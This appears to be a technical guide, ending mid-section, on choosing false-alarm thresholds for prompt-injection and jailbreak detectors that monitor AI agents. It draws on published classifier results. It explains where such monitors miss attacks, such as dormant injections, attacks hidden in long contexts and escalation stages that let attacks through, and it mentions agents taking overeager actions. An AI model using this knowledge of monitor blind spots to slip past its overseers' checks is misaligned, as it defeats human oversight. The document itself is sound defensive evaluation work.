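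If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Anyone who reads scores as probabilities and keeps the usual default of 0.5 is therefore treating a missed attack as no worse than a wrongly blocked email. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/21, or about 0.05.

That 0.05 applies to the probability of an attack in the company's own traffic. If a detector's scores are calibrated on a balanced set, their odds first have to be multiplied by π/(1 − π). When one input in 1,000 is an attack, a score of 0.999 therefore means odds of 999 × 1/999 = 1, an even chance. Combining this correction with the cost rule gives the odds at which the score should trigger a flag:

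score odds at the threshold = (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π)/π

| Base rate | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, a miss 20 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.98 |

So the email company should set such a detector's threshold at 0.98, even though it considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector would flag outputs with as little as a 1 in 19,000 chance of being an attack.

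All of this assumes that an input scoring near 1 is almost certainly adversarial, which is often untrue. If scores are calibrated on a balanced set, at most 0.1% of benign inputs can score above 0.999. Jacob and colleagues found 1.80% for Meta's original PromptGuard, 18 times that limit.

The costs also limit the FPR directly, without any use of the scores. Per input, a detector prevents π × R × C_M of harm on average and causes (1 − π) × F × C_F in false alarms. Running it makes sense only if

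F < R × π/(1 − π) × C_M/C_F

If 0.1% of prompts are attacks and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, even a detector that catches every attack is worth using only if its FPR is below 2%. The best threshold is usually much stricter than this break-even point, because lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while each extra 0.1 percentage points of FPR catches at least another 5 percentage points of attacks. The company's staff can handle an FPR of only 0.1%, so their workload is the tighter limit.

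In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used explicit weights of this kind for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard-benign prompts, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. Their validation data contained no hard-benign prompts, so the weight of 2 affected the final test score but not the thresholds.

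The weights of 50 and 5 apply to rates, not to individual prompts, so their ratio doesn't mean that one false alarm is ten times worse than one miss. One percentage point of FPR covers far more prompts than one point of missed attacks. Under these weights, a single miss counts about 100 times as much as a single false alarm if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 1,000 times as much if one in 10,000 is.

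### Capping the false-alarm rate instead

The cost rule depends on the base rate, which attackers can change quickly, and on the cost of a miss, which may be unknown. The Neyman-Pearson approach requires neither. The team chooses α, the highest FPR it will accept, and sets the threshold to t(α), the lowest value that keeps the FPR at or below α. This gives the highest recall possible within that limit. Only benign inputs determine this threshold, so an increase in attacks doesn't change it, and the scores don't have to be calibrated.

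*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, illustrates the difference between fixing the FPR and minimising total errors. It uses two classes whose scores follow normal distributions, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.65 keeps the FPR at 5% whatever the mix of classes, but the threshold that minimises total errors depends on the mix. When the class to be detected is twice as common as the other, that threshold drops to 0.65, and the FPR rises to 25.7%. When attacks are rare, with a base rate of 0.1%, it rises to about 4.45 and catches 0.7% of attacks, while the threshold of 1.65 still catches 64%.

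A cap is also a claim about future inputs, so data can only support it up to a point. In simulations, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) found that choosing a threshold with an FPR of at most α on the sample does not reliably keep the true FPR under α. Its remedy is a stricter threshold, chosen so that the true FPR exceeds α with a probability of at most δ. As *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) states, this takes at least

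ln δ / ln(1 − α)

benign scores. With δ at 5%, a 1% cap needs 299 benign inputs and a 0.1% cap needs 2,995. A team with a few hundred verified benign inputs can adopt a budget of 0.1%, but it can't show with this method that any threshold meets it.

The cost rule suits cases where the harm from both kinds of error can be estimated. For instance, a flag might only trigger a second check whose computing cost is known, and past traffic might give a decent estimate of the base rate. A cap on false alarms suits products that block users' requests, where the company can say how many wrongly blocked requests it will tolerate but not how much harm one successful attack would do.

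A team that caps the false positive rate (FPR) may accept all the false alarms the cap allows and still catch almost no attacks. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, PIGuard's 2.1% recall at a 1% FPR on AgentDojo would justify the false alarms only if a miss did at least about 476 times as much harm as a false alarm. It therefore makes sense to use rough estimates of both harms to choose the cap and, once the recall is known, to check that the detector is worth running.

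### What counts as one input

A rate of 0.1% could refer to windows of text, tool outputs, tasks or whole conversations. If a detector makes N independent checks and each has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At an FPR of 0.1% per output, the email agent, which reads five outputs per task, would have a false alarm in about 0.5% of its tasks. A coding agent that reads 100 outputs per task would have a false alarm in 9.5% of its tasks. In Liu's test, PIGuard had an FPR of 29.5% per output and 59.8% per task.

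A single document can require far more checks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, from September 2026, presents DeFuse, a small detector for injections that lie dormant until a later trigger, such as the user saying "thanks". DeFuse divides a document into overlapping 15-word windows that start five words apart, and uses the highest window score as the document's score. A 2,000-word document with an attack in it has 402 windows. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, DeFuse would flag 98% of benign documents with that many windows.

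The tests used 500 benign and 500 injected slices of email at each length. The last column below solves the formula for p, using the number of windows in a benign document:

| Words | Windows, benign document | AUROC | FPR at 0.5 | Implied rate per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.0000 | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 18 | 0.9999 | 30.6% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 98 | 0.9996 | 85.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 0.9986 | 98.4% | 2.1% |
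| 2,000 | 398 | 0.9978 | 100.0% | – |

DeFuse ranks attacks above benign documents almost perfectly at every length, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags every benign 2,000-word document. For documents of 100 words or more, a constant false-alarm rate of about 2% per window fits the results well.

To keep the FPR for whole documents at α, the rate per window has to be

α_window = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

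For α = 1% and 402 windows, this is 0.0025%, or one false alarm in 40,000 windows.

Neighbouring windows share ten of their fifteen words, so they are not independent. Without independence, a document's FPR can be anywhere from p, when all its windows fire together or not at all, to N × p (or 100%, if that is lower). False alarms that cluster in a few documents push it below the formula's value. The 2% in the table is therefore an effective rate, and the true share of windows above 0.5 is probably higher. If a team sets a window threshold with the formula and false alarms do cluster, the threshold will be too strict and will miss attacks unnecessarily. The simplest fix is to compute the threshold from the highest score in each whole document, using documents of the length that the detector will be used on.

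The FPR of a threshold chosen this way still depends on the length of the text. The DeFuse paper set a threshold for a 5% FPR on emails from the Enron corpus, which have a median of 38 windows. That threshold gave an FPR of 5.8% on other Enron emails, 46.0% on Wikipedia articles (193 windows) and 83.9% on US government reports (1,335 windows). The paper attributes the increase to the number of windows rather than the subject matter. The number of windows does explain most of the increase for the government reports, for which the formula predicts 88%. It explains less of the increase for Wikipedia, for which the formula predicts only 26%, and web pages of about the same median length as the emails had an FPR of 17.7%. Setting different thresholds for different lengths would therefore reduce the differences in FPR but not eliminate them.

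Detectors that score every token face the same problem on a larger scale. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.9% of ordinary short prompts but 44.0% of these long ones. A linear probe that averages over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long prompts, but it missed 99.1% of the attacks hidden in long contexts. They selected a probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It had an FPR of 1.2% and missed 3.0% of attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses similar smoothing, because one token with a spuriously high score could otherwise cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

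### What happens after a flag

A false alarm does the most harm when the system blocks the request, because the user loses a legitimate request. A milder response makes more false alarms acceptable. In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a probe checks tool outputs. When an output looks like an injection, the probe doesn't block it but adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the content as suspect. A false alarm then adds a few tokens and perhaps some needless caution. However, unlike blocking, a correct warning doesn't guarantee that the attack fails.

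Asking a person costs time on every flag, right or wrong, and people miss attacks too. If a review costs r and the reviewer stops a share h of the attacks they see, flagging pays when

p > r / (h × C_M)

Suppose a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a review. If the reviewer stops 90% of attacks (h = 0.9), it is worth flagging anything with an attack probability above 0.11%. If the reviewer stops 13.6%, the threshold rises to 0.74%. The 13.6% comes from an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), people caught that share of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while the auto mode's classifier caught 89%. This is a second-hand account of a company testing its own product, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, a team that plans to rely on human approval should measure h rather than assume it is close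 to 1.

#### Passing the input to a second detector

In a two-stage arrangement, a cheap detector screens everything, and a costlier one sees only what the first has flagged. If the system acts only when both flag an input, then

combined FPR = F₁ × (share of the first stage's false alarms that the second also flags)

combined recall = R₁ × (share of the first stage's detections that the second also flags)

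Suppose the first stage has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 10%, and the second, tested on all inputs, has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%. If their errors are independent, the combined FPR is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% and the combined recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the second stage handles about 10% of the traffic, and precision rises from 0.9% after the first stage to 30% after the second.

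Assuming that the two detectors make independent errors underestimates the combined FPR, because a harmless question about prompt injection can easily fool both. If the second detector flags 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 2%, the combined FPR is 1%, five times the estimate, and it can reach 2% at worst. Combined recall varies much less, from 85% to 90%, and is highest when both detectors miss the same attacks. The second detector therefore needs to be tested on the benign inputs that the first one flags, because its FPR may be much higher on those than on general traffic.

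The security weblog mbgsec (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for the two-stage classifier that judges Claude Code's actions. On 10,000 items of real traffic, the first stage alone had an FPR of 8.5%, and the two stages together had an FPR of 0.4%, so the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. But adding the second stage also raised the share of missed "overeager" actions, in which the agent went too far, from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

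A second stage of this kind can't catch attacks that the first stage lets through, so the first threshold should favour recall. In one of the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Users don't notice an escalation, so the acceptable escalation rate depends on the computing power available.

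Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on a probe. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and the rest go to a language model. If 0.1% of benign prompts score above the upper threshold, 8% fall between the two, and the language model flags 2% of that 8%, the combined false positive rate is 0.1% + 0.16% = 0.26%. The language model can't correct the 0.1% that the probe flags directly, so the upper threshold needs its own strict limit on false positives. In their tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars overlap.

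### What developers report about their own classifiers

Published rates give a rough idea of what companies accept in practice, but they count different things:

| Classifier | Reported rate | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | 0.05% of queries flagged | a month of live traffic |
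| Claude Code auto mode, both stages | 0.4% FPR | 10,000 items of real traffic |
| Gemini probe, ordinary prompts | 0.7% FPR | short coding prompts |
| Gemini probe, hard-benign prompts | 6.7% FPR | short cybersecurity questions |

The first row comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes classifiers trained to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. An earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but refused far too many harmless requests. With the improved version, Claude refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The 0.38-point rise is about 19 conversations in the sample, and Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that it was not statistically significant.

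In the results table of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the new system refuses 0.05% of production queries, about a third fewer than the previous generation's 0.073%. The paper instead compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% above, which makes the reduction look almost eightfold. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages over them are that it adds less computation, about 1% according to Anthropic, and has fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt.

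The 0.05% is also a flag rate, not an FPR, because it includes any real attacks the system flagged. It comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scores live traffic without acting on it. Attacks are rare enough that the FPR can hardly be above 0.05%, but the precision could be almost anything. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught 90% of them, 18% of its flags would be correct. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. The two stages' scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, which suggests that the stages miss different attacks. The comparison included no benign traffic, so it doesn't show whether they also raise different false alarms.

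Google's figures come from test sets, not from the probes running in Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's averages, they separate ordinary prompts from hard-benign ones. The selected probe's FPR was almost ten times as high on short, harmless cybersecurity questions as on ordinary coding prompts, and reached 11.5% on longer conversations about security. An average over all traffic can hide similarly high rates for a small group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions that its probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist may be refused far more often than once in 2,000 queries.

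## Setting each detector's threshold from data

A team that has chosen a false-alarm budget can compute the threshold from benign inputs alone. The calculation takes a few lines of code. It is harder to collect enough benign inputs and keep them separate from the training and test data.

### The procedure

For a target FPR of α:

1. Collect benign inputs from the traffic that the detector will screen, in the unit that it will flag, such as whole tool outputs. Have someone check that they are benign.
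2. Remove duplicates, and divide the inputs into threshold-setting data and test data.
3. Fix everything that affects the score, including the model, any judge prompt and the handling of long inputs. Then score the n threshold-setting inputs.
4. Sort the scores from highest to lowest. The threshold t is the k-th highest score, where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ and the brackets mean rounding down.
5. Flag an input only if its score is above t. Freeze t at full precision.
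6. Run the detector on the test data, and report the FPR and recall it has there.

With 2,000 benign inputs and a target of 1%, k is ⌊20.01⌋ = 20. The threshold is the 20th-highest score, and 19 of the 2,000 inputs score above it.

This threshold is one rank stricter than t(α), the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR at or below α on the inputs already collected. The stricter rank keeps the expected FPR on new inputs at or below α. A new benign score is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps around the n sorted scores, and k of those gaps lie above the k-th highest score, so the expected FPR is k/(n + 1). Using t(α) would raise it from 1.00% to only 1.05% with 2,000 inputs, but from 1.0% to 1.5% with 200. *RPP* (2026), a method for finding poisoned training samples, rounds α(n + 1) up instead of down, so its limit on the FPR is α + 1/(n + 1).

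#### Ties

Suppose 4 of 1,000 benign inputs score 1.0 and 30 score 0.95. The 10th-highest score is 0.95. Flagging only scores above 0.95 gives an FPR of 0.4%, and flagging 0.95 as well gives 3.4%, so no threshold gives 1%. The strict comparison in step 5 keeps the FPR within the budget but lets through every attack that scores 0.95.

Judges that write their probability as text are especially prone to this. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied the related problem of detecting phishing and spam email, using about 40,000 messages. Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, while a fine-tuned BERT classifier returned 1,176. To target a 1% FPR, the study set one threshold from a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails and another by applying the procedure above to 2,000 other legitimate emails.

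| Detector | FPR, validation threshold | Recall | FPR, k-th highest score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Sampling error can't explain Claude's 4.0%. If later emails come from the same source, a threshold that flags at most 1% of 1,705 emails has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a true rate above 2%. More likely, the validation threshold equalled a score shared by a group of emails, and all of them were flagged. In that case, the improvement comes mostly from the handling of ties, and a strict comparison on the validation set would have achieved nearly the same improvement.

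Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% at an FPR of 1.1%. But 17.2% of its decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email could be blocked one day and delivered the next. Averaging several runs works better. With the model's temperature above zero, the mean of three runs had 105 different values instead of 33, and recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2% at an FPR of about 0.5%. Where a judge's token probabilities are available, they give a finer score from a single run.

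### Other rules for choosing a threshold

Papers also choose thresholds that maximise F1, macro-F1 or Youden's index, which is recall minus FPR. These rules can disagree widely on the same scores. Take an invented detector that gives only the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, tested on 20 attacks and 60 benign inputs:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign flagged | Recall | FPR | F1 | Macro-F1 | Youden's index |
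|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 2 | 45% | 3.3% | 0.581 | 0.740 | 0.417 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 6 | 65% | 10.0% | 0.667 | **0.780** | 0.550 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 11 | 80% | 18.3% | **0.681** | 0.774 | 0.617 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 16 | 90% | 26.7% | 0.667 | 0.748 | **0.633** |

Capping the FPR at 5% gives a threshold of 0.8, maximizing macro-F1 gives 0.6, maximizing F1 gives 0.4 and maximizing Youden's index gives 0.2. The highest resulting FPR is eight times the lowest.

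The thresholds that maximise F1 and macro-F1 also depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set. With 60 attacks and 60 benign inputs, both metrics are highest at a threshold of 0.2. With 600 benign inputs whose scores are spread in the same way, both are highest at 0.8. A team that maximises F1 on a balanced benchmark would therefore deploy a threshold with an FPR of 27%, even if attacks are rare in its own traffic. F1 also has a flat peak here, between 0.667 and 0.681 over three thresholds, so small changes in the detector can move the maximum to a very different threshold.

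The thresholds selected by Youden's index and by the FPR cap don't depend on the share of inputs that are attacks. But Youden's index gives one percentage point of FPR the same weight as one point of lost recall. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, equal weighting makes sense only if a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Some papers describe the cap as a way of maximising recall. *SearchInject* (2026), which screens web-search results for pages planted to carry injections, describes its rule as maximising recall while quarantining at most 0.5% of clean results. Its threshold of 0.973853 quarantined 0.498% of clean results and caught 80.4% of planted pages in the data used to set it.

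### How much benign data is needed

A threshold set on a few hundred inputs can produce an FPR far from the target, even if later traffic comes from the same source. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n independent benign scores, with no ties, the realized FPR follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is close to √(α(1 − α)/n), where α is the target FPR.

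The chance of a bad threshold can be worked out directly. The realized FPR exceeds some rate x exactly when fewer than k of the n scores fall in the top share x of all benign scores. For n = 200 and k = 2, the chance that it exceeds 2% is therefore the chance that none or one of 200 scores falls in the top 2%:

0.98^200 + 200 × 0.02 × 0.98^199 = 1.8% + 7.2% ≈ 9%

For a target of 1%:

| Benign inputs (n) | Rank (k) | Standard deviation of FPR, in points | Chance that FPR exceeds 2% | Rank that keeps FPR at or below 1% with 95% probability |
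|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 | 13% | none |
| 200 | 2 | 0.70 | 9% | none |
| 500 | 5 | 0.44 | 3% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.22 | under 0.1% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | almost zero | 84 |

If the threshold is set at the kth-highest benign score, the relative error in its false-positive rate is about 1/√k. That is about 70% for the second-highest score and about 10% for the hundredth-highest. Stricter budgets therefore need proportionally more data. With the email company's budget of 0.1%, 2,000 benign outputs give the same relative error as 200 would with a budget of 1%, and reducing the error to about 10% requires 100,000.

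These figures assume that the inputs are independent. *SearchInject* counts a page once for every query that returns it, so a single odd page can add many false alarms, and the threshold is less certain than the number of results suggests. Duplicates and near-duplicates left in the data have the same effect. If 2,000 tool outputs are 200 different ones repeated ten times each, the table's row for 200 inputs is the better guide.

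The test in step 6 also has sampling error, so the true FPR may be above zero even if the measured FPR is zero. If the true rate is x, the chance of no false alarms in n independent inputs is (1 − x)^n, which drops to 5% when x is about 3/n. So after zero false alarms in 100 test inputs, the true rate could still be 3%. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 clean τ-bench outputs in Liu's comparison, so its true rate on such outputs is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, if the outputs count as independent.

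Live traffic provides plenty of inputs, but their labels are unverified. Suppose the email company takes a day's 100,000 outputs, treats them all as benign and uses the 100th-highest score as its threshold. If 80 of the day's injections are among the top 100, only about 20 benign outputs score above the threshold. The FPR is then 0.02%, a fifth of the budget, and the detector misses attacks it could have caught. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this kind of label error by lowering the threshold. If the company instead keeps only outputs that an older filter let through, it loses many of the benign outputs that look like attacks, and the threshold ends up too low.

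### The link to conformal prediction

The procedure is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new score with the ranks of earlier ones. For a new input x, Bista and colleagues compute

p(x) = (1 + number of benign scores at or above the score of x) / (n + 1)

and flag the input if p(x) ≤ α. This produces the same decisions as the k-th highest score with a strict comparison, including when scores tie. The p-value is not the probability that x is benign. It says how unusual the score would be for a benign input.

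A new benign input has at most an α chance of being flagged if the benign inputs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new input with any earlier one wouldn't change the probabilities. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, even if the detector is bad. It doesn't ensure high recall, and GPT-4o's was 56.4%.

The false positive rate (FPR) is at most α only on average over the sets of benign inputs a team might have drawn. The team draws only one set, and the threshold it gets from that set may be too low, which would keep the FPR above α for as long as the threshold is in use. In the simulations in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, only about half of the thresholds set for a 5% FPR kept the FPR at or below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

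The last column of the table applies the paper's stricter rule, which lowers recall, especially when there is little data. With 2,000 inputs, moving from rank 20 to rank 13 lowers the expected FPR from 1.0% to 0.65%. With 500, moving from rank 5 to rank 2 lowers it to 0.4%. A team that can tolerate an occasional FPR of 1.3% may prefer the ordinary rank, but a team that has promised customers an FPR of at most 1% needs the stricter one.

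### A 1% cap from 100 queries

*PVDetector* (July 2026) is a useful test of this arithmetic. It protects agents restricted to one purpose, such as a recipe assistant, by measuring how strongly the model's hidden states match a direction associated with policy violations.

The lowest threshold that keeps the FPR at or below 1% on the 100 benign queries is the second-highest score among them. Its expected FPR on new queries is 2/101, or 2.0%. There is a 74% chance that the true rate exceeds 1% and a 40% chance that it exceeds 2%.

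The paper's results fit this closely. For seven combinations of a text agent and a model, the FPRs on test queries were 0.34%, 0.85%, 1.32%, 1.34%, 2.04%, 2.68% and 3.67%. Five of the seven exceed the cap, and the average is 1.7%. Two competing methods with thresholds set by the same rule, the perplexity filter PPL and JailGuard, exceeded the cap in seven of ten tests and averaged 1.9%. Many of these tests share queries or models, so the 17 results are not independent. Still, the small number of queries is enough to explain the excess, even if the traffic did not change.

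This weakens the paper's comparisons of false-positive rates. It reports that PVDetector had a lower FPR than PPL, JailGuard and AttentionTracker under the same threshold-setting method. But all of these rates scatter around 2% by chance, and AttentionTracker ran at its default settings, according to the appendix. The paper also attributes an FPR of 0.85% to its choice of model layers, compared with 1.69% to 2.54% for three alternatives. None of the four versions missed an attack in that test, and chance could easily produce the differences in FPR. The evidence on recall is stronger, because PVDetector missed no attacks in the test where its FPR was 0.34%.

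One of the test sets may also have included the queries used to set the thresholds. For an agent that monitors a production line, the paper reports false positive rates of 1.33% for AttentionTracker and 3.67% for PVDetector. Those are 4 and 11 out of 300, the number of benign queries that the researchers generated for this agent. No test set of 200 or fewer queries can produce both percentages. If the 100 threshold-setting queries were among the 300 rather than additional to them, PVDetector's rate on the other 200 was at least 5%.

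Other recent studies use somewhat more data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets thresholds for 1% and 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. The standard deviation of the FPR is 70% of the target at 1% but only about 30% at 5%, so the 5% results are considerably more reliable. *Confidently Wrong* uses 399 benign prompts, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points.

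Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate inputs to set the threshold. When they repeatedly drew smaller sets from their 2,000 emails, the standard deviation of BERT's FPR fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They report a standard deviation of zero for 2,000, but only because every draw of that size contains the same emails. A new set of 2,000 would still give a different threshold.

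### Common mistakes and their signs

A threshold chosen on the test set to meet a target FPR has an FPR just under that target by construction. If every detector in a table has an FPR of exactly 1% and the paper mentions no separate benign data, the thresholds were probably chosen on the test set. The uneven rates in *PVDetector* suggest that its thresholds were chosen on other data. Choosing on the test set is legitimate if the result is presented as a best case. Shire and Kim picked thresholds on their hard-benign inputs to see whether any could reach a 5% FPR there. For their fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier, the lowest FPR with a recall of at least 50% was 15.5%, so no threshold could have met the 5% target while keeping that recall.

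A less visible error is to set the threshold on data the detector was trained on. The detector tends to score benign inputs it has seen lower than new ones, so the threshold comes out too low. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026) measured this in a system that uses brain signals to confirm an agent's actions. With a target of 5%, the rate of false confirmations was 9.1% when the model had trained on the threshold-setting data and 5.3% when it had not. Users of a released detector may not know what it was trained on. Liu found 31% of BIPIA's clean emails in PIGuard's training data, so BIPIA's emails are a poor choice for setting PIGuard's threshold. An FPR that is much higher on new inputs from the same source than on the threshold-setting data suggests that the detector was trained on that data.

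The same problem can arise when choosing other settings. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for text and images, searched many configurations for those with an FPR of at most 0.1% on validation data, then chose the one that missed the fewest attacks. Luck on that data probably helped the chosen configuration. *SALLIE* therefore reports its FPR on separate test data, and notes that 53 text configurations met the limit, which reduces the concern that a single one did so by luck. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) warns that its conformal guarantee doesn't hold conditional on choices made from the threshold-setting data. *PVDetector* used 30 pairs of example prompts because that number gave the best FPR and recall, but it doesn't mention using separate data to choose it.

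Near-duplicates on both sides of the split make a threshold look more dependable than it is. At a 1% target, the rates on two independent sets of 200 inputs should differ by about one percentage point. If several detectors all match their targets to within a tenth of a point on samples of that size, the sets probably overlap. Exact matching won't catch every near-duplicate, because tool outputs from one template may differ only in a name or a date. A safer split keeps everything from one template, document or conversation on the same side. *Confidently Wrong* removed duplicates within and across its sources, and found no near-duplicates shared between sources.

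If scores are rounded or saturated, the results may stay the same when the target FPR changes. In the phishing study, Claude's recall and FPR were the same at targets of 1% and 5%, and GPT-4o's were the same at 0.1% and 1%. Saturation can also reduce recall to zero. If 15 of 1,000 benign inputs score exactly 1, the threshold for a 1% FPR is 1, and no attack can score above it. Rounding the threshold can have the same effect. For example, the original PromptGuard needed a threshold of 0.99988, which becomes 1.00 at two decimal places. It helps to count the distinct scores near the threshold.

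Some papers recompute each detector's threshold for every benchmark, as Liu does, but a product that can't tell the kinds of text apart has to use one threshold for all of them. Readers can recognize this practice by a table that shows the same FPR in every column and lists no thresholds. Reporting the thresholds would show how much they vary between benchmarks, and adding a row for one fixed threshold would show how much the FPR changes with the traffic.

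## Checking that the threshold holds on other traffic

A threshold that flags 1% of one kind of benign text may flag 4% or 20% of another, even if it was set using many inputs. The FPR depends only on the highest benign scores, which can rise a lot when the traffic changes, even if most scores stay about the same.

### How the upper tail moves

Suppose a detector's scores on curated instructions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A team sets its threshold on these instructions, then runs the detector on traffic that differs in one of three ways. Every score could be 0.5 higher. The mean could stay at 0 while the standard deviation rises to 1.3. Or 5% of the traffic could come from a newly connected tool whose harmless outputs have a mean score of 2.5, while the other 95% is unchanged.

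| FPR on curated instructions | Threshold | FPR if all scores are 0.5 higher | FPR if the spread is 30% wider | FPR if 5% comes from the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 12.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.48% | 0.87% | 1.5% |

New traffic multiplies the false positive rate (FPR) most when the FPR budget is strict. The new tool raises the average score of all traffic by 0.125, but it multiplies an FPR of 0.1% by 15. The email company would get about 1,480 false alarms a day, 1,390 of them from the tool.

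Scores can also fall. If every benign score were 0.5 lower, a threshold chosen to flag 1% of benign inputs would flag only 0.24%, and the team would miss attacks that a lower threshold could catch within the 1% limit. Users don't complain about missed attacks, so the problem is easy to overlook.

Collecting more inputs from the original source doesn't solve either problem, because the conformal guarantee usually doesn't cover inputs from a different source.

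### Thresholds from curated prompts on real users' prompts

*Beyond AUROC* measures this effect for five jailbreak detectors, four of which use a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. It records how the malicious ones are interleaved with the nearest benign ones, and its score reflects how unusual the pattern is across layers.
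- A linear probe is trained on the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect analyses the model's hidden states.
- Windowed perplexity, the baseline, measures how improbable stretches of the text are and needs no reference prompts.

The researchers ran each detector with four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which gives 20 combinations. They set every threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR with Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages to chatbots, ToxicChat and WildChat. The FPRs on ToxicChat were:

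| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 combinations exceeded 5% on ToxicChat, and 19 did on WildChat. The exception both times was HiddenDetect with Mistral.

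The Dolly thresholds also made most detectors look better at catching attacks. With Llama-2, MTK's recall averaged 96.5% over twelve families of jailbreaks at the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% when the threshold was set on ToxicChat prompts. At the Dolly threshold, MTK's FPR on ToxicChat was 23.6%, although a reader who knew only the 5% budget would assume it was 5%. With Mistral, switching to the ToxicChat threshold lowered GradSafe's average recall from 75.4% to 35.0%, but raised HiddenDetect's from 3.7% to 9.4% because its Dolly threshold had been too strict.

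#### Other explanations for the excess

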